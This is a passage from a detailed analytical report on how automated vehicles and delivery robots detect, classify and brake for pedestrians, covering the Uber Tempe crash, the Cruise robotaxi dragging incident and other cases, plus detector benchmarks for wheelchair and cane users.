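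The confusion comes partly from the technical report, in which the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the same report describes the special rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if the software could not classify anyone there as a pedestrian.

The analysis in the NTSB's final report settles the matter, although the factual part repeats the ambiguous sentence. It states that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not give them the goal of jaywalking. The NTSB attributes the failure to label Herzberg correctly to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it calls a challenge for any automated driving system. This fits the rest of the technical description. The software could label a person a pedestrian anywhere, but it did not predict that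 a person away from a crosswalk would cross.

The two flaws would need different repairs. More reliable labels require better training data or a better network, and developers may never eliminate the errors. The missing goal was a choice that Uber's engineers could change directly. The engineers also had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Uber's operator training covered them, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

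### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its earlier plan to steer around Herzberg no longer worked, because she had moved further into the lane. (Preliminary findings in May 2018, as Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported them, gave 1.3 seconds.)

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, it held back any braking for the hazard while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over.

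After that second, the car braked up to the limits if they allowed it to avoid the collision. If they did not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and a second without braking brought the car about 19 m closer at this speed. The permitted braking could therefore become sufficient only if the hazard went away or turned out to be less serious than it had seemed. If a person kept walking into the car's path, the system would give the alert and slow the car gradually, the weakest response available.

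Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because it feared false activations. The worry was legitimate, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not link these to hard braking.

The system also suppressed braking for a second without alerting the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that the system gave an alert when it suppressed braking, but according to the final report the alert came only when the second was over. That was 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

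### What braking could have achieved

If jerk has a limit *j* and deceleration a limit *a*, the brakes need a time *t* = *a*/*j* to reach full permitted strength. For Uber's car that was 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that were left. While the braking builds up, a car with initial speed *v* covers:

distance = *v* × *t* − *j* × *t*³ / 6

and loses *j* × *t*² / 2 of its speed. It covers the rest of the stopping distance at constant deceleration, as in the ordinary formula.

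At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the point of impact. The table shows what immediate braking would have achieved under different limits. The second row uses the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The third also allows the full braking that police measured for this car on this road, 0.92 g or about 9 m/s².

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 22 m |
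|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits at the time (5 m/s³, 7 m/s²) | 40 m | 35 mph |
| Higher jerk limit (20 m/s³, 7 m/s²) | 30 m | 23 mph |
| Higher jerk limit and full braking power (20 m/s³, 9 m/s²) | 25 m | 16 mph |

These figures are idealised because they ignore any delay before the brakes respond and the gentle slowing already under way. By this estimate, action suppression alone made little difference to the impact speed. Without the pause, a car braking within Uber's own limits would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The jerk limit made a much larger difference. With the strongest braking in the table, the impact speed falls to 16 mph, at which a pedestrian has a much better chance of survival. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, enough time for Herzberg to walk another 0.6 m and perhaps be almost clear of it.

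An earlier decision would have made hard braking unnecessary. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was doing 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. Under the original limits:

- while braking builds up: 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 ≈ 25.6 m, with the speed falling to 15.0 m/s
- at full permitted braking: 15.0² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 m

The car needed about 42 m in all to stop and had roughly 50 m. It would have covered the spare 8 m in 0.4 seconds, so the software could have waited until about 2.2 seconds before the impact and still stopped the car within Uber's cautious limits. Even then, Herzberg was in the next lane, so the software would have had to predict her path correctly to decide to brake.

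### The Volvo system that Uber had switched off

The car came from the factory with Volvo's AEB system, City Safety, which responds to pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. It was inactive whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

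Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The manufacturer ran this simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also doing between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, although City Safety reacted to pedestrians and cyclists only up to 43 mph. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed track using the same model of car at the correct speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

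Because City Safety braked for both pedestrians and cyclists, it could have confused the two and still responded to Herzberg.

### The operator and the company

The operator was watching a television show, which her account streamed to her phone throughout the trip. Video from a camera facing her shows that she looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

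The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This estimate is probably conservative. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop when travelling at 44 mph, but a braking car covers much less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. At 0.92 g the car stops within 21 m, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking, so full braking just over a second before the impact would have been enough to stop in time.

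Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had cameras pointing at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked this operator's. Until autumn 2017, each car had two people in it, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

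The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who supervise a system that seldom fails gradually pay less attention to it, which researchers call automation complacency. She chose to stream and knew it was against the rules, but even a conscientious person finds it hard to stay alert in that job. Uber relied on a single operator to handle the emergencies in which its software held back from braking.

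The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety, but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board traced to an "inadequate safety culture". The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. Her impairment may explain why she did not get out of the way, but it did not affect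 the software's response, since a sober person walking at the same pace would have produced much the same sensor data.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed every rule that had contributed to the wrong predictions and the failure to brake. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also put a second person back in the car.

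City Safety now stayed on while the ADS was driving. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority in each situation. The two technical problems that had justified switching City Safety off thus took no more than nine months to solve.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. This version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

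This is the company's own result, for a crash its engineers had already studied for months. It is plausible, since by the calculation above about two seconds would have been enough. However, the new version also contained changes not described here, so the test cannot show which changes mattered. It also gives little evidence of how the software would have handled a different unusual shape, such as a wheelchair user crossing at the same place.

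It is also uncertain how many more false activations would occur without action suppression. Uber told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the crash happened on a road with a 45 mph limit.

### Was it a failure of classification, design or oversight?

How long the software kept a label for Herzberg mattered at least as much as whether the label was correct, though much of the press coverage treated the crash as a failure to recognise a pedestrian. If the software had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, it could have projected her path from her measured speed, which would probably have saved her. An occasional correct label would have achieved nothing, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the next change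 of class would have erased the history of her movement again. Even a constant bicycle label might have saved her, because the software would have had about five seconds of steady sideways movement to set against its assumption that bicycles follow their lane.

The software's design explains the crash better than the individual errors do. The software could predict a collision with an "other" object only once that object was in the car's path. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, but the car needed about 2.1 seconds' notice to stop from 44 mph within Uber's braking limits. However well its sensors worked, it could not have stopped in time for any unidentified object that entered its lane at the same speed and distance. A better classifier would have made such cases rarer, but some people will always look unlike the training examples, and the software had no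 adequate response to them.

The NTSB looked beyond the software's flaws mainly because the system was experimental. Developers test such systems because they still fail, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around them. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and nobody was checking whether the remaining operator watched the road. In a statement added to the final report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The NTSB's argument is convincing as an explanation of why Herzberg died, because an attentive operator would probably have saved her despite every flaw in the software.

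The operator's inattention does less to explain why the car did not brake. An attentive operator would have hidden the design fault without removing it, and the same software would have hit the woman in a car with nobody at the wheel. For anyone who wants to know which people an automated car will stop for, the central fault was that Uber made the prediction of a person's movement depend so heavily on a classification that the software could not keep consistent.

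In keeping with its emphasis on oversight, the board recommended safety reports from developers, a review of those reports by NHTSA, stricter applications for testing in Arizona and other states, and a proper safety management system at Uber. None of its six recommendations deals with how an ADS should classify people or predict their paths. In draft testimony to the US Senate that month, the NTSB (2019) said it remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies testing such cars. Uber had by then fixed its software, but nothing required those companies to check whether theirs also discarded a person's tracking history when it reclassified them.

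## Which other incidents turned on how a person was classified?

None of the later incidents described here repeats the Tempe crash, in which the software kept changing a person's class until it was too late to brake. The closest is a 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco. The software classified a woman correctly for half a minute, lost her when another car hit her, and did not register afterwards that she was under the robotaxi. In the other incidents, the available evidence suggests that the problem was the person's position, their next movement or the time left to brake, rather than a wrong class.

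### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and released the analysis with many passages removed (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the analysis's several timelines, using only the published documents. The table combines both sources.

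| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | | The software classifies the woman as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | | The software loses her track and from then on recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
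| −0.3 | | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | | It drives off again |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

As the robotaxi approached, its software classified the woman correctly and correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time. Even though the classification was correct, the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. Koopman points out that this is hard to reconcile with a California rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must take care and slow down.

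The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. However, it compared each path only with the robotaxi's, so it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide.

After the Nissan hit her, she tumbled over its bonnet and roof, and the software no longer recognised her reliably. The robotaxi braked because its sensors detected "occupied space" directly ahead, and Cruise had designed the software to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. This fallback did not require the software to classify her, but it came so late that the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact.

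Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped before hitting the woman if its software had ordered braking the moment she landed, when it was 6.55 m from the point of impact. A real system takes time to react, so it would have needed an earlier warning. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi was still about 23 m from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. After a full second to recognise the danger, it would have had about 15 m left, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

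Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a person through such an impact. That may be true, but a driver who sees someone hit in the next lane can brake without knowing where the person will land. Koopman similarly argues that the software had enough information to recognise that something dangerous was happening nearby. Exponent, however, doubted that a reasonable human driver would have avoided the collision, mainly because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

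### What the software registered after the impact

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the type of object and partly on where on the car the impact occurred. For this purpose, it put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group, and everything else, including vulnerable road users and unclassified objects, in another. It would therefore have responded the same way whether or not it recognised the woman the car hit, and Exponent concluded that her intermittent classification did not contribute to the car's response after the impact.

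The software misidentified the location of the impact, which it inferred from where it had tracked objects just beforehand. By then the woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a less severe response, pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made its position appear unacceptable, so it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

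Exponent's conclusion about classification is convincing for the choice of manoeuvre, but it does not settle what happened during the next seven seconds. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The software might have stopped the car if it had recognised a person's legs by the rear wheel, although the published analysis does not confirm that it had a rule for this. The car eventually stopped because her body was holding back one wheel, and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a vehicle fault.

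People recognised the situation much faster. According to Koopman, remote staff in Arizona received a three-second video within seconds and saw the woman on the bonnet. The car was already pulling over when they connected to it.

Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023. The company wrote in its recall notice, quoted in NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". It added that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business.

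### A fallen scooter rider beside a Zoox robotaxi

A similar gap appeared 19 months later in a robotaxi from another company. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider collided with an empty vehicle owned by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, at a San Francisco junction. heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes the company as saying that its vehicle was stationary at the time, whereas Claims Journal (2025) reported that it was turning at low speed. Both report that the rider then fell next to the vehicle, which continued its turn and then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries.

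Zoox explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA. When the vehicle was stationary, moving at less than 0.5 m/s or about to set off, it could stop detecting a vulnerable road user lying right beside it, and drive away. The company updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

It apparently made no difference whether the software labelled the rider a scooter user or a pedestrian, since Zoox describes the fault as affecting vulnerable road users in general. The fault arose from the person's posture and position. Someone lying against the side of a vehicle is partly hidden from its sensors and probably looks unlike most people in the training data. The software could presumably miss a wheelchair user who had tipped over, or a child who had fallen off a bicycle, for the same reasons.

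NHTSA's public comment on the recall, reported by NBC Miami, advised road users to be careful because drivers may wrongly predict the path of a cyclist or scooter rider. The advice is sensible but does not describe this fault, because the rider was already on the ground and the software only needed to keep registering that someone was there.

Zoox argued that the risk did not exist at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That alert helps only if the vehicle waits for staff to respond. Cruise's vehicle also alerted people but drove off before they could assess the scene.

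### Two people whom the sensors detected

On 26 August 2021, a self-driving Toyota e-Palette shuttle with an operator on board hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, on a pedestrian crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. His injuries were not serious, but the BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reported that he had to withdraw from his event.

Toyota (2021) published its own analysis four days later. The shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator checked that it was safe and restarted the shuttle, then began to slow it manually. The sensor detected a pedestrian coming towards the junction and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes. The shuttle hit Kitazono before it stopped.

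According to this account, neither detection nor classification failed. Toyota blamed the arrangements at the junction, which had no traffic lights and only two guides, too few to watch everyone. It increased the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20, put more crew in the shuttles and raised the volume of their warning sound. But the account gives no speeds, distances or times, so readers cannot judge whether the sensor detected Kitazono as early as it should have.

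The louder warning points to a problem that the class "pedestrian" does not capture. Most people who see a vehicle approaching a crossing will hesitate or step back, and other road users rely on this. A blind pedestrian may not react to a quiet electric shuttle. Software that predicts how pedestrians will respond to the vehicle can therefore classify a person correctly and still mispredict their response. Toyota does not say that this happened in Tokyo, where the operator had decided to restart the shuttle.

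Classification also seems to have had little to do with a more recent crash involving a child. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its technology detected the child as soon as the child emerged, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

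If Waymo's account is right, a better classifier would hardly have helped, because the sensors could not have seen the child any sooner. In such a case, safety depends on the car choosing the right speed to pass a double-parked vehicle outside a school at drop-off time, which requires it to anticipate people it cannot yet see.

### A delivery robot and a mobility scooter

Delivery robots come much closer to wheelchair and scooter users than cars do. On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. The robot then braked suddenly and the two collided, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), which draws on video Chaney recorded.

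Serve Robotics told Inside Edition that the robot had come to a full stop "after attempting to cede the right of way" (*Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash*, 2025). A fuller explanation appears only in a summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, so it deserves some caution. According to that summary, Serve attributed the event to its prediction system misreading the pedestrian's intent and to the fail-safe stop that followed.

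According to Serve, the robot was trying to let Chaney pass, so it had evidently detected him. The word "pedestrian" suggests that the software may have treated him as someone on foot, but it could equally be a spokesperson's word for anyone on a pavement. If the software did make that error, it would matter because a walker can stop within a step or turn sideways past an obstacle, while a mobility scooter needs more room to stop or turn.

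A sudden stop is also questionable as a safe response. Stopping is usually the best way for a car to avoid hurting a person ahead, but a robot that stops just in front of a moving scooter becomes an obstacle. Chaney said the jolt could have knocked him over if he had been on crutches.

### The woman, the wheelchair and the duck

In one of the best-known encounters between a self-driving car and a wheelchair user, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, came across an elderly woman in a powered wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the street with a broom. No one was harmed. Johnson (2014) reported in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* that the car "stopped and refused to go farther".

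Google's managers told the story for years as evidence that a car can cope with things its programmers never imagined. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, said he could never have come up with the scenario himself, according to Government Technology's *Google tests autonomous cars for weird situations on surface streets*. He thought the car must be able to recognize a strange situation and then wait. John Krafcik, the project's chief executive, told an industry conference that no line of code dealt with such a scene. In his version, which WardsAuto reported, the woman was riding in rough figures of eight, and the car waited until the way was clear and then drove on.

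Engage Web's *Duck duck Google search giant reveals road hazards* summarises a monthly report in which Google explained that it gave its car the ability to detect unfamiliar objects and other road users, rather than teaching it to handle each odd incident.

Google does not seem to have said how its software classified the woman. The classification may not have mattered, because her path was unpredictable whatever she was called, and the car waited. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, treated unidentified objects as stationary.

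Waiting does little harm on a quiet street, but much more on a fast road. The story is also an anecdote that the company chose to share without data, and versions differ on whether the car needed help to start moving again.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

These accounts are good evidence of how collision avoidance systems can fail. One documented case shows that a robotaxi can lose track of a person lying beside it, and other engineers can check their own software for the same fault. But the accounts are nearly useless for estimating how often a fault occurs, or whether wheelchair users face a higher risk than people on foot.

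In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those ended in a collision and three in an injury. These figures do not give a collision rate, because they leave out pedestrians whom the cars passed without conflict. NHTSA's summary also does not separate wheelchair or scooter users from other people. The agency reports that the car "took avoiding action" in all five collisions, which presumably includes the quarter of a second of braking on 5th Street.

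Larger collections of crash reports do not solve this. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed hundreds of reports to classify what causes trouble for automated cars. They found that ordinary reports cover the location, the damage and who was at fault, but few datasets describe the conditions and what everyone was trying to do. The reports also clustered around a few causes, so the team added cases from news headlines and personal experience.

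In Tempe, a federal agency examined the car's data, but in these other incidents each explanation of what a system perceived comes from the company that built it or, for Cruise, from a consultancy it paid. Companies can be selective about what they disclose. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found that staff at those briefings relied on a video to show the dragging and did not point it out, although a poor internet connection disrupted the video in three meetings.

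Even when a company publishes an analysis, outsiders seldom get the perception data. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, noted that Cruise had heavily redacted Exponent's work. The redactions cover most of the description of the perception software and even the heading of a section about the moments before the impact. Readers can learn that the classification became intermittent, but not which other classes the software assigned to the woman or with what confidence.

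Which cases become known depends on publicity. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and without it Serve would probably not have explained anything. If an ordinary car's automatic emergency braking fails to respond to a wheelchair user, the driver is responsible for the crash, and the police have little reason to ask how the camera's software classified the wheelchair.

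## How well do detectors recognise people with wheelchairs, canes, scooters and pushchairs?

Camera software can learn to recognise wheelchair users well. In the most detailed published test, the best detector scored higher on people in wheelchairs than on people walking without any aid. But it had been trained on thousands of images of the same three wheelchairs in the same car park, and no comparable test has been found for detectors trained only on ordinary driving data. Scores for cane users were very low, although this matters less for braking than it might seem.

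### How researchers score a detector

Researchers compare the boxes that a detector draws with the ones annotators drew. They measure box overlap (intersection over union), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose an annotator's box around a wheelchair user is 60 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right:

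overlap = (45 × 100) / (6,000 + 6,000 − 4,500) = 4,500 / 7,500 = 60%

This detection counts as correct if the test requires 50 percent overlap and as wrong if it requires 75 percent. In both cases it would locate the person accurately enough for a car.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a set of images shows four wheelchair users, and the detector reports "wheelchair" five times:

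| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No, a person with a walker | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | No, a shopping trolley | 60% | 75% |

A developer who accepts only detections above 0.8 gets perfect precision but finds half the wheelchair users. Average precision (AP) summarises the results at all thresholds in one number. In this example it is the average of the precision at each correct detection, with a zero for the person the detector never reported: (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 69 percent. Many studies use a stricter version, which repeats the calculation for ten overlap requirements from 50 to 95 percent and takes the mean. Below, AP refers to this stricter version unless the text gives a single overlap requirement.

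The detector may have drawn an accurate box around the fourth wheelchair user but labelled her a pedestrian. The test would then count a miss for the wheelchair class and a false detection for the pedestrian class, even though a car that brakes for pedestrians would still stop for her. A low AP on a test with narrow classes can therefore mean that the detector overlooked people or that it confused one class with another.

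### The Montréal dataset

Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal, in three sessions on one day. The volunteers took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The team annotated over 28,000 images and divided the people in them into nine classes. When one person pushed another in a wheelchair, the team drew one box around the pair, one around the pusher and one around the seated person.

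The team then took seven well-known detectors, already trained on a general collection of photographs, and trained them further on about 22,000 of the new images before testing them on another 5,156. The table gives the best and worst AP among the seven for each class, and the best AP when 50 percent overlap was enough to count as a correct detection.

| Class | Best AP | Worst AP | Best AP at 50% overlap |
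|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as a pair | 74.4% | 42.2% | 98.3% |
| Lone wheelchair user | 72.2% | 34.9% | 88.9% |
| Wheelchair user with a pusher | 70.8% | 35.9% | 97.6% |
| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair | 59.9% | 26.3% | 95.9% |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9% | 37.6% | 79.5% |
| Person walking with a walker | 52.2% | 8.4% | 71.6% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 44.2% | 12.7% | 61.3% |
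| Person without an aid | 44.1% | 23.1% | 66.2% |
| Cane user | 14.0% | 4.7% | 26.5% |

YOLOX had the best average precision in six of the nine classes. The detectors probably did so well on wheelchairs because wheelchairs are large and have a distinctive shape. A cane is only a few pixels wide. Liu and colleagues report that all seven detectors often confused cane users with people who had no aid, which lowers the scores of both classes.

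The last column supports that explanation. Even when 50 percent overlap was enough, the score for cane users reached only 26.5 percent, so slightly misplaced boxes can't explain most of the problem. The box counts also point to confusion between classes. In the longer of the two test clips, YOLOX combined with a tracking program reported 65,796 boxes, close to the annotators' 64,678. But it reported 26,140 boxes for people without an aid, compared with the annotators' 17,383. It seems to have found roughly the right number of people but labelled too many of them as ordinary pedestrians, though false detections could be offsetting some misses in the total.

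Mistaking a cane user for someone without a cane is harmless for the decision to brake, but it could matter for path prediction, since a cane user may need longer to cross and someone with a white cane may be unable to see the car.

A person pushing an empty wheelchair is the closest case in this dataset to a person pushing a bicycle, because both walk behind or beside a wheeled frame. The best AP for this case was 44.2 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detectors mistook the empty wheelchair for an occupied one, an error that would make a car brake for two people instead of one.

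The results for partly hidden people are harder to interpret. YOLOX's AP was 56 percent for people in full view and 13 percent for those partly hidden, but its recall rose slightly, from 80 to 85 percent, so it was still finding the hidden people. The fall in AP must come from detections that counted as wrong, and some of those may be an artefact of the scoring. If a test covers only hidden people but counts the boxes around everyone else as errors, even a good detector will have low precision.

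The tracking results are more worrying for a car. Liu and colleagues fed the detections to three tracking programs. In the longer test clip, the combination of detector and tracker with the best tracking score produced 451 separate tracks instead of 35. Some of the extras were probably brief false detections, but many must be real people whom the program lost and then tracked as somebody new. Each new track starts without a tracking history. A tracker that keeps losing people can therefore accidentally have much the same effect as the deliberate rule that made Uber's software discard Elaine Herzberg's history in Tempe.

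### What the Montréal scores can't show

The volunteers were graduate students acting out scenarios, and none used a mobility aid in daily life. A person who has used a wheelchair for years is likely to move differently. The camera filmed people from the top of a 4 m pole, whereas a car's camera films them from about head height, and they are often behind parked vehicles. The recordings contain no moving traffic, darkness or rain.

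The detectors were also trained and tested on the same classes, the same equipment and the same car park. Two test clips give an idea of how much this helped. One came from a session kept out of the training data, and the other from a session that supplied more than half of the training images. For cane users, every combination of detector and tracker scored below 10 percent on the first clip, while the best scored above 60 percent on the second. The camera position also differed, but the gap is so wide that the detectors had probably learned what particular volunteers and scenes looked like. Most of the test images came from the session kept out of training, so the AP scores in the table are lower than they could have been, but even that session took place on the same day in the same car park.

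The 72.2 percent figure for lone wheelchair users suggests that a standard detector can learn to recognise them from enough labelled examples. It is weak evidence of how well a car would recognise them if its detector had been trained on hardly any.

### Thermal cameras at a junction

*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) uses 11,196 annotated images, taken in all four seasons by eight infrared cameras mounted on poles at a real junction. The aim was to give people who need it a longer green light, with up to 6 extra seconds for someone with a wheelchair, crutches or a walker, up to 8 for a blind person, and up to 3 for someone pushing a bicycle or a pushchair.

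Three of the 12 classes were "person with bicycle", "person with pushchair" and "person with wheelchair". The annotators drew one box around the person and the object together, reasoning that the position of one relative to the other helps the detector recognise both. The detector therefore doesn't have to find a thin bicycle frame separately from the person pushing it.

Their adapted YOLO detector reached an AP of 89.1 percent across the 12 classes, and 95.1 percent at 50 percent overlap. Fourteen standard detectors trained on the same images scored between 79.5 and 88.8 percent, so the labelled images seem to matter more than the detector's design. The adapted detector's AP fell to 71.5 percent for smaller figures. Ni and colleagues give only overall scores. One of the 12 classes is cars, and people with aids are much rarer in the images than people without, so the average could be high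 even if the score for wheelchairs or pushchairs is poor. The scores may also be too high if neighbouring images from one video were in both the training and the test set.

The trial of the traffic light itself reveals something that AP doesn't measure. Each camera delivered a processed image every 0.36 seconds. In one setting, the controller ended the extra green time as soon as a single image showed nobody with a mobility restriction on the crossing. It then allowed enough time in only 13.4 percent of cases, because the detector kept losing people who were still there. When the controller waited for two such images in a row, the figure rose to 77.2 percent, and with three to 92.7 percent. (Delays in the equipment added some green time by themselves, so the results at a real junction would be better: 32.3, 95.4 and 96.6 percent.)

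Waiting for another image makes little difference at a traffic light, but a car at 40 km/h travels 4 m in 0.36 seconds, and its software has to choose an action even while the detector is missing the person. A detector with an excellent AP can still miss a person every few images, and the car's safety then depends on whether the tracker keeps the person's track between detections.

### Other datasets of people with mobility aids

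Most of the remaining datasets serve other purposes. Ni and colleagues describe a dataset of over 17,000 images, all recorded indoors, for a hospital robot. It has classes for wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. Another dataset, by Mukhtar and three colleagues, has 5,819 images. Their detector finds the person and the mobility aid separately and then pairs them by how close they are, whereas the thermal study puts both in a single box.

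X-World, which Ohn-Bar and three co-authors presented in 2021, takes its images from a simulator. According to Liu and colleagues, it has 72,000 images and six categories of people, including wheelchair and cane users. A simulator can repeatedly put a wheelchair user in front of a car at night without endangering anyone. But simulated streets lack the variety of real ones, so a detector that does well in X-World may do worse on real streets.

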